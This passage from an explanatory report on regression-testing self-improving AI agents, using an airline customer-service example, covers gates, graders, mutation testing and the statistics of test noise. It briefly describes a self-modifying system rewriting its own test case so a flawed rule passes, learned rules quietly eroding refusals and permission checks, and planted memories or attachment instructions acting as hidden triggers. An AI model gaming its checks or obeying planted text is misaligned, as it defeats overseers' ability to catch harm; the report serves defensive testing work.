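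The gates described earlier offer only partial protection. GRASP and FGSE rerun tasks that the agent has already solved, which would reveal that it has stopped refusing harmful requests only if those tasks include requests it correctly refused. In Shang and colleagues' gate, a model reads each rule for unsafe advice. This may catch an instruction to send data to a stranger, but a strategy for fixing software would give it nothing to flag, even if it weakens the agent's safety.

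A team should rerun its refusal, permission and privacy tests even when a learned rule seems unrelated to safety. Suppose an airline's agent learns "if you can't find a booking, search with other details until you do". This helps customers who mistype their booking reference, but it could also help a stranger find someone else's booking.

| Test case | Correct response | How the rule could cause harm |
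|---|---|---|
| A caller has a passenger's name but the wrong reference, and asks when she flies | Reveal nothing without the right details | The agent searches by name and reads out the itinerary |
| A customer wants to move a colleague's flight | Ask for the colleague's permission | The agent finds the booking and moves it |
| A customer wants help forging a hospital letter | Refuse | The agent looks for another way to obtain the waiver |
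| A customer mistypes the reference but proves who he is | Find the booking and help | None, unless a later change makes the agent too cautious |

The first case would pass a test that only checks whether the agent found the right booking. The last case helps catch excessive refusals, because an agent that refused everything would pass a test set made up entirely of forbidden requests.

In their checklist for companies that deploy learning agents, Shao and colleagues similarly recommend automatically running a safety-critical test suite before any change that an agent makes to itself goes live. They don't test how well this works.

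Mao and colleagues tested a safeguard that inspects rules rather than rerunning safety cases. A model removes any unsafe passages it finds in each new skill, and the system later retires skills that have led to harm. On OpenClaw, the safeguard reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks there from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version accepted a repaired skill only if the agent still did well when it repeated some harmless tasks. That version reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%.

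Much of this benefit may come from managing the library better rather than from the safety checks. A version that used the same controls but judged skills only by their usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and completed 72.0% of the tasks. With 150 final tasks in each condition, the difference between 8.0% and 4.0% is six tasks. However, unsafe skills reached the agent in 30.7% of tasks under that version, compared with 8.7% under the full safeguard.

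GRASP compares each proposed rule with the current library, which could allow refusals to decline gradually. If 20 rules each eliminated one refusal in 100, each loss might pass as chance variation, but together they would eliminate 20. The airline should therefore compare its safety results with those of the agent without any learned rules. It can reuse that baseline until the model, prompt or tools change.

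Regression tests should also run the safety cases with as many rules in the context as the agent normally loads. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe as they retrieved more memories, even though each memory was harmless. At 12 cents per session, running 50 safety cases five times would cost $30, which is affordable for a rule that affects every booking.

### Rare triggers and missing rules

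Even a large set of safety cases can miss a rule that does harm only in unusual circumstances. If a rule causes harm in one request out of 1,000, there is about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that 200 randomly chosen test requests will miss it. Tests built around the rule's trigger are more likely to find the problem, but only if the rule's stated trigger is the real one. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) shows that a planted memory can stay inactive and then influence several later conversations.

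A rule can also pass a test because the agent never loaded it. On OpenClaw, one of the learning methods that Mao and colleagues tested wrote very broad unsafe skills, but the agent didn't retrieve any of them in the new session, so they caused no harm there. A differently worded request might have brought one into the context. The test should therefore place the candidate rule directly in the context, as well as let the system retrieve rules as usual.

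Deleting a rule can be as dangerous as adding one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a system may discard memories that matter for safety, leaving the agent with no record that the restriction existed. A rule against reading card numbers aloud is easy to lose because it rarely improves a measured result. Before retiring the rule to save space, the airline should run the privacy cases without it.

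Tests can't cover every trigger, so the airline also needs to know where each rule came from. If a rule about fee waivers came from a customer's attachment, the airline can reject it without testing it. This is another reason to store each rule with its source transcript and to limit which text can become a rule.

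## What belongs in the test suite?

The narrower version of the airline's rule waives the change fee if a close relative has died or is in hospital. To test it, the airline needs cases where the rule should apply, cases where it shouldn't, and cases that seem to have nothing to do with it.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result | Where to find such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A customer's brother has died and she wants a later flight | Fee of $0 | Past conversations that staff have checked |
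| Boundary | A customer's neighbour is in hospital | Fee of $150 | The policy, with one condition changed |
| Already solved | A customer adds a bag and mentions no emergency | Bag added, nothing else changed | Past conversations the agent handled correctly |
| Safety or permission | A man asks to move his sister's flight because their father has died | Ask for the sister's permission | Permission and privacy rules |
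| Missing information | The booking database stops responding during a bereaved customer's request | Explain the problem, promise nothing | Faults that engineers simulate |
| Past incident | The agent waived the fee for a board meeting | Fee of $150 | Complaints and incident reports |

The test suite should include a case where a brother asks to move his sister's flight after their father's death, because a learned rule can weaken permission checks that it never mentions. The death meets the condition for a waiver, but the brother still has no right to change her booking.

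Teams easily forget to test cases where information is missing. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, makes these one of four compulsory types, alongside ordinary, boundary and hostile requests. In Song's example, an agent that moderates product reviews can't retrieve the moderation policy, and the user presses it for a best guess. The agent should leave the review unpublished, admit that it can't retrieve the policy and pass the review to a person. No controlled experiment supports Song's method, but cases with missing information can expose real mistakes. For example, an agent that has learned to waive fees for bereaved customers may promise a waiver before it can open the booking.

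### Finding boundary cases before customers do

Staff will think of cases like the board meeting only after they happen, but the airline can find them earlier by working through the conditions in its policy. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for customer-service agents. Its tool extracts business rules from the agent's prompt and tool descriptions, and adds some that a language model infers from general knowledge. It then splits each rule into the situations that permit an action and those that forbid it.

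For the fee rule, let R mean that the person is a close relative, D that the person has died, and H that the person is in hospital. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule and its opposite are:

waive if (R ∧ D) ∨ (R ∧ H)

charge if ¬R ∨ (¬D ∧ ¬H)

The second line gives two kinds of boundary case, a neighbour in hospital and a father at home with a broken arm. The tool has to negate the whole condition rather than one part of it, because a customer whose father hasn't died may still qualify if the father is in hospital.

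AgenTest next searches the database for a booking that fits the situation, or edits one until it does, and a language model plays the customer. Quan and colleagues tried this on the airline, retail and telecom agents of the public benchmark τ²-bench, with two underlying models. The customer's behaviour made a large difference. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 504 tests with a plain request exposed violations of only 6 rules. After two more rounds, in which the customer might state a false premise or agree before hearing the details, the total rose to 89 rules. Some of the increase may come from running three times as many tests, but the airline's test about the sick neighbour should probably also have a version in which the customer says "your colleague already approved this".

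People still need to check the rules that the tool extracts. The researchers judged 12% of its 551 detailed rules to be wrong, including 17 that had lost a condition. One of those let the agent compensate a gold member who hadn't complained. AgenTest tests only one rule at a time, and most of the violations that it missed but other methods found came up in long conversations with several requests. The airline's suite therefore needs some customers who want to change a flight, add a bag and ask for compensation in one conversation.

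### Replaying past work

The cases for intended uses and solved tasks come mostly from past conversations. To reuse a conversation, the airline has to save the request, the starting state and the accepted outcome.

*Historical Regression Testing of AI Agents Using Dynamic State Reconstruction* (Muthukumar, 2026) proposes testing coding agents on past users' tasks. It appears on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors publish ideas, and describes a design without showing that it works. The system keeps "time capsules", each with a past user's prompt, a pointer to the state of the code at the time and the tests that showed success. When someone changes the agent's rulebook, the system rebuilds each old environment in an isolated container or virtual machine, and the agent attempts the original task under the new rules.

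The airline's capsule for the father in intensive care would hold the customer's messages, the booking before the agent changed it, the policy in force that day and the expected outcome, a fee of $0. Staff should check that outcome against the policy instead of copying what the agent did. If the agent once waived a fee by mistake and the customer was delighted, an unchecked capsule would require every later version to repeat the mistake.

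The easiest way to replay a conversation is to give the agent the tool results from the original run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay, as opposed to live replay, in which the agent uses current systems. Live replay doesn't work for a conversation about a flight that has already left. But mock replay can fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. Song notes that if the recorded results are returned in a fixed order, an agent that looks up the policy before the booking, when the original run did the reverse, gets the wrong result. Song's remedy is to replace each tool with a stand-in that uses the details of the request to find the right recorded result.

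A new rule is supposed to make the agent act differently, but even the stand-in has no recording for an action the original agent never took. The airline would do better with a working copy of its booking system. It also needs a model to play the customer, because the customer's recorded replies stop making sense as soon as the agent asks a different question.

Saving the starting state when a conversation starts is much easier than reconstructing it later. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had only the logs of real coding sessions, so they rebuilt each user's files from what the agent had read and written. They then repeated the original tool calls in the rebuilt workspace, and a model scored how closely each result matched the log. The average score was 0.9175 out of 1, and 82.6% of the workspaces were accepted. The airline can avoid this work by copying the booking record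 at the start of each conversation.

A saved state also needs checking. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes restoring each snapshot five times and comparing digests, which are short codes computed from the data. All 144 checks passed, and the method caught all 45 errors that the researchers introduced on purpose. But it can't detect that data was never saved. If the airline forgot to store the customer's hospital letter, all five copies would lack it and still match.

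Two further checks can show whether the finished case tests anything. *ProbeAgent* (2026) requires that a known correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails. The second requirement is hard to meet in the case where the customer only asks what would happen in an emergency, because the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never answered would pass a test that checked only the database, so the grader has to check the reply too.

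When the airline writes a test case from a past incident, it can run the case on the version of the agent that went wrong. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) does this for ordinary software, and allows changes to the test's surroundings but not to its inputs or expected results. The board-meeting case should fail when the agent has the broad emergency rule in its context. If it passes, perhaps because the simulated customer never uses the word "emergency", the case needs repair.

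### Repairing and retiring old cases

If the airline cuts its change fee to $100, every case that expects $150 will fail even though the agent is right. Staff should correct the expected fee and rerun both the current library and the proposed one, because the earlier results no longer allow a fair comparison. They should delete a case only when the situation it tests can no longer arise, for instance because the airline has abolished change fees.

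Song wants reviewers to approve every removal, and forbids removing a failing case just to get a change accepted. A system that proposes changes also may not alter the criteria used to judge them. Without that restriction, an agent could get its emergency rule accepted by rewriting the board-meeting case to expect a waiver.

Under Song's method, each failure in real use becomes a permanent test. Once the repair goes live, the case joins a protected set that developers can't use for tuning. If someone opens a protected case to debug a change, that case moves to the ordinary suite and a new one takes its place.

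These two instructions don't fit together well, because whoever repaired the emergency rule was looking at the board meeting case. That case may later be a fair test of unrelated rules, but the airline should add new variations to test the repair itself, such as a client crisis or a missed product launch.

A test suite becomes expensive to run if cases are rarely removed. Song proposes running 5% to 15% of the suite on each change: every safety case, every case for the rule in question, every past regression and a sample of ordinary requests. The full suite runs before release.

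### What should the grader look at?

The simplest grader is a verifier that reads the fee from the booking database. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it misses any fault that leaves the record looking right.

In Quan and colleagues' study, 60% of the runs that broke a business rule on one model, and 59% on the other, left no sign of it in the final state. In 42% and 37% of them, the agent hadn't changed the database at all. In the others, it left a record that a correct run could also have produced, for example after changing a booking without a clear yes from the customer. These percentages apply to the violations that AgenTest found, and it is designed to look for breaches of procedure. If an airline's agent mostly got the fee wrong, more of its faults would show up in the database.

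The alternatives are to check the steps the agent took, or to have a language model read the conversation and judge it.

| What the agent does | Final state | Steps | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waives the fee for a board meeting | Catches it | Catches it | Usually catches it |
| Opens a stranger's booking and changes nothing | Misses it | Catches it | May catch it |
| Moves the flight before the customer agrees | Misses it | Needs help to recognise agreement | Usually catches it |
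| Promises a waiver but never records it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| Looks up the policy first, then charges correctly | Passes it | Fails it if the order must match exactly | Usually passes it |

The last row shows why a grader shouldn't require the same steps as the original run. AgenTest instead checks specific requirements, such as that the agent changes a booking only for its owner. Ordinary code runs these checks where it can, which covered 85% of them in the plain tests. A model judges the rest and must support its verdict with quotations from the transcript. If a quotation isn't there, the check stays undecided.

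This combination agreed with the researchers' own reading on 1,476 of 1,512 runs. The 36 disagreements were 34 false alarms and 2 missed violations. τ²-bench's grader, which relies mainly on the final database, did much worse. It marked 28 runs as failures, but the researchers found a broken rule in only 7 of them, although some of the other 21 may have failed in other ways.

A model judge needs its own tests before use. Shi and colleagues had two people score each piece of work independently and a third decide the final score. They then revised the judge's instructions over several rounds until its scores came closer to the human ones. The airline could do the same with a few hundred old conversations. It should still use code wherever code can decide, because FGSE accepted more than twice the share of harmful rules when a model's judgement replaced its verifiers. Song counts a safety case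 as a failure if the judge can't reach a verdict, which seems right for a request to see a stranger's itinerary.

### Can a rule be judged by reading it?

Running the whole suite takes hundreds of sessions, while a model can read a proposed rule in seconds. Two systems from 2026 decide what to store by having a model read the proposed rules.

*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes SkillPivot, which edits an agent's skills after failures. It finds the step where a failed run went off course, has a stronger model continue from there, and writes an edit based on the difference between the two endings. A reviewer model then compares the old skill with the new one and gives two scores between 0 and 1, one for keeping the useful parts of the old text and one for adding a general lesson rather than a patch for one task. The edit takes effect if both scores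 are at least 0.5. The paper calls this step "regression-gated", although the step doesn't involve running the agent.

A reviewer of this kind could notice that an edit deletes the line about checking who owns a booking, but it can't observe how the agent will apply the new text. It also sees only the skill, so if the airline's fee policy is in the system prompt, the reviewer has no information showing that "emergency" is too broad.

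In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the agent's success rate on questions that require tools rose from 53.2% to 59.4% over six rounds of edits. That result is for the whole method, and removing the reviewer slightly raised accuracy in some groups of tasks. They respond that review prevents bad edits from building up over the long term, which is plausible but supported mainly by argument. The evidence for this reviewer is therefore much weaker than for gates that rerun tasks.

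ConsistencyGate (Zhang and Li, 2026) checks facts before an agent stores them. It prompts a model five times to rate how strongly the source text supports the fact, from 0 to 1, and stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested it on sets in which half of the candidate facts were false.

| Test set | False entries without the check | False entries with it | Correct facts rejected |
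|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 50% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Long real conversations | 50% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Shorter conversations about people's lives | 50% | 36.7% | 7% |

Zhang and Li treat the synthetic result as an upper bound, because the texts are short, clear and generated by the same model that checks them. The real conversations are harder. The third set had 41 correct facts and 41 false ones, and the published rates imply that the check accepted about 22 of the false ones. Other models did better. With Llama-3.3-70B, 19.0% of the entries the agent stored from the long conversations were false, although the check still rejected 32% of the correct facts.

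This check would catch a rule that the model invented, such as a waiver for gold members that the conversation never mentioned. It would probably accept the broad emergency rule, because the transcript shows a customer reporting an emergency and an agent waiving the fee. It could also accept an instruction that an outsider planted in an attachment, since the attachment supports it word for word.

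Having a model read stored text to decide whether to retire it is also risky. Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, give the example of a user who drives a blue sedan and later mentions test-driving a hatchback, but may well still own the sedan. In cases like this, where the later remark only hinted at a change, one model that read the stored fact and the remark retired 39.2% of the facts. With a more careful prompt and the user's original message, it retired only 15.5%, but the share of real changes it caught fell from 93.1% to 77.8%. These were facts about people rather than rules, but an airline's agent could make the same mistake with a rule when a customer says "I heard you don't charge for changes any more".

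Reading candidates first is a sensible way to reject bad ones before running resource-intensive tests. Reading is enough to rule out a candidate that invents a policy or deletes a safety instruction, without running 500 sessions. A candidate that passes this review still has to go through the test suite.

### Testing the suite with known faults

The airline can find gaps in its suite by writing bad rules on purpose and putting them through the gate, a technique software engineers call mutation testing. It might try "waive the fee for any emergency", "if you can't find a booking, search by name", and a version of the library without the rule about card numbers. If the search-by-name rule passes, the suite lacks a case in which a stranger asks for someone's itinerary.

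Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to ten multi-agent systems. They made 1,084 faulty versions, each with one change, such as a missing handoff between agents or a missing restriction on a tool. One system has an agent that answers general questions and must not change seats. Without that restriction, customers still get their answers, so most tests pass. To catch the fault, a test has to ask that agent to change a seat.

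They compared three simple test suites, counting only faults that at least one of their available tests could detect:

| Test suite | Changes in how the agents worked | Forbidden tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks close to the first agent | 72% | 56% |
| One or two tasks per agent, like a benchmark of task success | 56% | 50% |
| A random tenth of the available tests | 49% | 40% |

Suites like these detected the removal of a restriction less often than any other kind of fault, in 19% to 28% of cases. They also missed most of the faults in which an agent lost its instructions. A fourth suite, with a test for every connection and restriction, detected every fault, but only because the researchers used its tests to decide which faults counted. The other three suites are the researchers' imitations of common practice. Even so, the result supports writing at least one test for every action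 the agent must not take.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) uses the same idea to test a gate. GPT-4.1 sorted support tickets into queues and had to follow rules such as never asking for a password. One faulty prompt left out the main safety constraints. On 60 tickets from each of two datasets, the share of responses that followed the rules fell from 97% and 93% to zero, and the gate rejected the prompt. Accuracy rose slightly, from 28% to 35% on one dataset and from 38% to 40% on the other, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have let the prompt through.

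A single ticket would probably have exposed this fault. A second faulty prompt, which biased the sorting, also failed on both datasets, even though compliance on one fell by only about one ticket in 60. The published comparison includes no harmless change, so a gate that rejected every change would have produced the same results.

The airline should therefore include edits that ought to pass. Bhardwaj suggests swapping a word in the prompt for a synonym. Suppose "waive the fee" becomes "don't charge the fee" in the fee rule, and the agent's decisions stay the same. If the gate rejects the edited rule, the grader is too strict or the results are too noisy.

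The test suite also needs faults that do only a little damage. A good model is Maiorano's ordinary prompt revision, which wasn't meant as a fault. The new version answered faster and included policy reminders, but compliance fell from about 97% to 89% on one dataset and from 96% to 88% on the other, across three runs of 200 tickets each. A learned rule is more likely to cause a decline of that size than a collapse to zero.

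## How much evidence separates a regression from chance?

Suppose the airline tests its fee rule and the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 87%. The rule may have caused the drop, or it may be due to chance. Distinguishing the two for a drop this small requires more test cases than most of the gates described so far use.

### Why one run per case misleads

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. With one run per task, the reported success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. An apparent improvement of two or three points could therefore be noise.

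These figures may not hold for other work, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to measure the spread on their own tasks. It also describes one configuration that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks in which a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 three times, which looks like a consistent fault rather than bad luck. A single run of each model could not have shown whether its score was consistent. Scores varied most on long tasks across several applications.

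Running the same case repeatedly measures that case better but doesn't replace having more cases, so forty cases run five times each are not 200 independent results.

### Running both versions on the same cases

The airline should run the agent with and without the rule on the same cases. Otherwise one version may simply get easier customers. Suppose it does this with 200 cases:

| | Passes with the rule | Fails with the rule |
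|---|---|---|
| Passed without it | 171 | 9 |
| Failed without it | 3 | 17 |

The success rate fell from 90% to 87% across 200 cases. Of these, 188 had the same result under both versions, so they don't favour either one. The other 12 were 9 new failures and 3 new successes, and McNemar's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a split that uneven. If the rule made no difference, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.15.

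So a harmless rule would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The airline hasn't established a loss of three points, but it hasn't ruled one out. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 0.4. If the two versions had faced different sets of 200 customers, the same success rates would have given a wider interval, from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 3.2.

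The airline would need roughly 520 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of this size, with the same mix of changes.

Some cases will change between pass and fail even if the rule does nothing. A case that passes 90% of the time under both versions has a 9% chance of passing under the old version and failing under the new one, and the same chance of the reverse. Two hundred such cases would produce about 18 new failures and 18 new successes. The airline can measure how many results change by chance by running the current version twice. Where the test environment allows it, Tang and colleagues also give both versions the same random seeds, which removes some of the noise.

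### Proving harm or proving safety

A gate that rejects a rule only when p is below 0.05 would accept the fee rule, despite the possible loss of six points. Such a gate also becomes less likely to reject a harmful rule as its test suite shrinks. With 20 cases, it couldn't reject a rule that broke fewer than six.

The alternative is a noninferiority test. The airline first chooses the largest loss it can accept, say two points, and then promotes a rule only if the results make a bigger loss unlikely. The fee rule would fail this test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) includes such a test in its framework for self-improving agents.

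This standard is demanding. If 6% of cases change by chance, a rule with no effect would need about 930 cases for an 80% chance of passing. Useful rules can pass with fewer cases, since a rule that truly gains two points would need only about 230.

Machine-learning engineers faced the same problem before agents became common. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) presents a system in which a team states the precision it wants before testing a new model. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.9% reliability would take about 38,000 labelled cases under a standard general-purpose bound. The system's optimisations reduce the number needed for tests of this kind to around 2,000. At 12 cents per agent session, running 2,000 cases with and without a rule would cost $480. An airline might pay that to test a fee rule,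 but not to test a note about pnpm.

### What a clean test shows

A team usually hopes for no failures on boundary cases, but passing 16 tests doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. A rule that mishandles 10% of such cases passes all 16 about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). With no failures in 16 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 17%, the value of q that solves (1 − q)¹⁶ = 0.05.

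| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

FGSE's default gate runs 16 boundary tests and sets a failure limit of 5%, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be more than three times the limit. The gate compares the observed averages directly with its limits. Tang and colleagues' theorem covers a different decision rule, which uses confidence bounds. Under that rule, the lower bound on the gain must clear the minimum, and the upper bounds on both kinds of harm must stay within their limits.

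The default tests are far too few for that stricter rule. Suppose the airline applies the theorem's formulas to three proposed rules, with a total error of 5% split evenly among the three measures. Sixteen clean boundary tests would give an upper bound of 39%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 206 clean tests, and limiting regression damage to 1% would take 1,375. With only eight usefulness tests, no rule could pass even if it fixed all eight cases, because the margin of error would exceed the largest possible gain.

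The formulas are conservative, since an exact calculation with the same error split needs 102 clean boundary tests rather than 206. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover FGSE's experimental results, because they come from the default gate, and it applies only to customers like those in the generated tests.

### AgentAssay: stopping when the answer is clear

Running hundreds of tests on an obviously good or bad rule is wasteful. AgentAssay, a framework Bhardwaj published in March 2026, tries to avoid this by checking the evidence after each run and allowing an inconclusive verdict.

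Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval from the observed success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above 85% and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With 90% observed success, the lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end just reaches 85%, and the agent passes.

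When AgentAssay compares two versions, a fail requires a statistically significant drop that is also large enough to matter. A pass requires no significant drop and enough runs to have probably found one, so a version can't pass just because the test was too small. In the board-meeting case, detecting a fall from 95% success to 70% with 90% probability takes 36 runs of each version, while detecting a fall to 90% takes about 470.

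The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential method keeps a running score that starts at zero. In a test to distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. Testing stops with a pass at −2.25 or a fail at 2.89. Twenty straight successes from the start are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail. In a mixed run, one failure cancels about six successes.

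Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with roughly 100 for a test of fixed size. The paper's example gives 34 runs for the 80% agent, but its formula doesn't support that figure. The stopping limits account for repeated checking, but a team that reruns an ordinary significance test after every batch and stops at the first favourable result will make more errors than it expects.

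In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing took 22 runs instead of 100. But every agent passed every run, and nobody had introduced a fault, so the result shows how quickly the method approves an agent that always passes but not how often it catches a faulty one. The paper also reports that "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features such as tool use and output length, detected changes 86% of the time. Because no fault had been introduced, some or all of those detections could be false alarms.

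AgentAssay's claimed saving of 100% comes from analysing stored runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that these can't show how an agent behaves with a new rule. Stored runs of the old version can still halve the work if they are representative. The suggested cap of 30 runs for routine checks is also low. With 30 runs of each version, a simple comparison would catch a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 75% a little less than half the time.

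When the verdict is inconclusive, a person reviews the change. If the change is a learned rule, the airline has the easier option of leaving it as a candidate until there are more results.

### Regimes: a gain of 18 points that shrank to four

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) shows what can happen when a gate accepts any change that doesn't make results worse. The agent answers questions about long chat histories from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions. It usually finds the right passages but often draws the wrong answer from them. A language model examines the failures and proposes changes, mostly instructions to add to the agent's prompt, such as "count and combine across all sessions".

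Each proposal goes through four gates in order:

1. A program checks its format, the code it imports and the length of any added instructions.
2. The proposal runs in an isolated environment.
3. The agent answers the 50 questions used for diagnosis. The targeted kind of failure must become rarer, and overall accuracy must not fall.
4. The agent answers 100 held-out questions. Accuracy must not fall.

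The system records every diagnosis, proposal, gate result and promotion in an append-only event log. Anyone with the log and the saved model responses can replay a run exactly and see why a change took effect. But a replay returns the same answers each time, so it can't measure how much the agent varies between runs. Nakajima estimates that variation at two to four points by comparing separate runs.

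In an early run, accuracy on the diagnosis questions rose from 70% to 88%, while accuracy on the held-out questions rose by only four points. The promoted instructions included examples about counting weddings and comparing sale prices, which suited particular diagnosis questions. The run saved only the average held-out score, so nobody can count how many held-out answers the instructions fixed and how many they broke.

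Nakajima then repeated the process on five new divisions of the 500 questions and saved every answer. The table shows the final agent's results on the 100 held-out questions.

| Split | Changes promoted | Accuracy | Newly right | Newly wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 74% → 82% | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 2 | 77% → 83% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 23 | 1 | 71% → 76% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 4 | 78% → 88% | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
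| 101 | 6 | 78% → 79% | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |

Four splits improved by five to ten points, which is reasonable evidence that the changes helped on this benchmark. Only split 5 remains significant after correcting for five tests, and its p-value doesn't account for the four promotions along the way. The splits also draw on the same 500 questions, so they aren't independent.

The averages did not show some specific risks. In split 7, an instruction to use the most recent value made the agent get a question wrong about how many times someone had worn a pair of shoes, which required adding up several mentions. Another instruction discouraged the agent from replying that it couldn't find an answer. That could lead it to invent answers, but only six held-out questions tested this. The agent got all six right, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 39%.

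If a gate accepts any held-out gain of zero or more, a change with no effect has at least an even chance of passing. For example, Nakajima lists five prompt changes promoted in sequence on split 101, with held-out gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The fourth fixed five answers and broke five, and the fifth fixed seven and broke six.

The paper describes each gain as a comparison with the agent just before the change. But gains of seven and nine points would then have left the agent well above its starting accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its final accuracy of 79%. The gains appear to be comparisons with the original agent, because in both split 5 and split 101 the last gain and its counts exactly match the total for the whole run. If so, the gate let accuracy fall by nine points between the third and fourth changes because the agent was still as accurate as it had been at the start.

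Across these five splits, the held-out gate rejected only 2 of the 16 proposals that reached it. Of the original 44, one had already failed the format checks and 27 had failed on the diagnosis questions. The diagnosis gate therefore made most of the rejections, although Nakajima's summary credits the held-out gate with rejecting many overfitted changes.

Nakajima proposes raising the threshold to two points and stopping when changes no longer produce gains larger than the noise. Neither proposal has been tried. Two points is only two questions, which is at the low end of the estimated noise. With 12 changed answers, a significant result needs a net gain of at least eight. A gate that strict would have rejected the final improvements in splits 11 and 23, which were probably real, so adding questions would help more than raising the threshold.

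### Using the same test set again and again

The gate in split 101 used the same 100 questions for seven proposals. Each decision affected what the model proposed next, so the later proposals were partly selected to suit those questions.

*TAME*, a November 2026 paper that shares its name with the agent-memory study mentioned earlier, measured this effect. An editor rewrote a prompt while an acceptance rule made 100 decisions on one small validation set. With ten items per category, the final prompt's gain was 0.068 higher on that set than on separate test items when the editor could see the validation items, and 0.046 higher when it couldn't. Hiding the validation items therefore removed only about a third of the exaggeration, and the rest came from choosing among many prompts on a small set. With 40 items per category, the exaggeration was close to zero whether or not the editor could see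 the validation items.

Testing many rules causes a similar problem even on new cases. If each useless rule has a 5% chance of passing, about ten of 200 will pass. A gate that tests one rule on many cases raises false alarms for the same reason. With 50 separate tests at the 5% level, a harmless rule has a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of 50 p-values to be below 0.001, the next below 0.05/49, and so on. This prevents most false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect, so the airline would need more runs per case.

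Teams can control different kinds of error over a long series of rules. The framework in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful. With a 5% limit, 40 accepted rules might include two harmful ones. According to *TAME*, a method called SGM instead limits the chance of accepting even one harmful change during the whole run. The airline could use the looser standard for rules about the tone of replies and the stricter one for rules about other passengers' data.

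Another remedy is to reveal less about each test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the rule-writing model only whether a proposal passed, and spreading the permitted error over every possible history of decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible histories. If the airline divided a 5% error equally among them, ruling out a 5% failure rate would take 194 clean tests instead of 59, a little more than three times as many despite the 1,024-way split. The drawback is that the model no longer receives information about which customers its rule mishandled, so it has less information for narrowing the rule.

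Thresholdout, an older method from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), allows some numerical feedback. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows with the square of the held-out set's size. The added noise would make Thresholdout a poor fit for an airline with only 50 test cases.

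For a busy airline, fresh cases are probably the simplest answer. New conversations arrive every day, so staff can check a sample each month and replace the cases the gate has used most. The airline could use one group of conversations to write rules, a second for routine gate decisions, and a third, kept sealed much like Song's protected cases, for occasional audits. Nakajima recommends a similar third set for the final agent.

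### When fifty small losses add up

Small losses can add up in an agent's ordinary work, just as they can in its refusals. If the airline's agent starts with a 95% success rate and each of 50 rules lowers it by one point, the agent ends at 45%. If each rule instead breaks 1% of the cases the agent still handles correctly, it ends at about 57%. A gate that compares each rule only with the version before it may accept all 50, because a one-point loss on a 200-case test is only two cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

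The loss shows up in comparisons with a fixed reference version. The next table assumes that chance alone produces six new failures and six new successes in each comparison, and that each rule adds two more failures.

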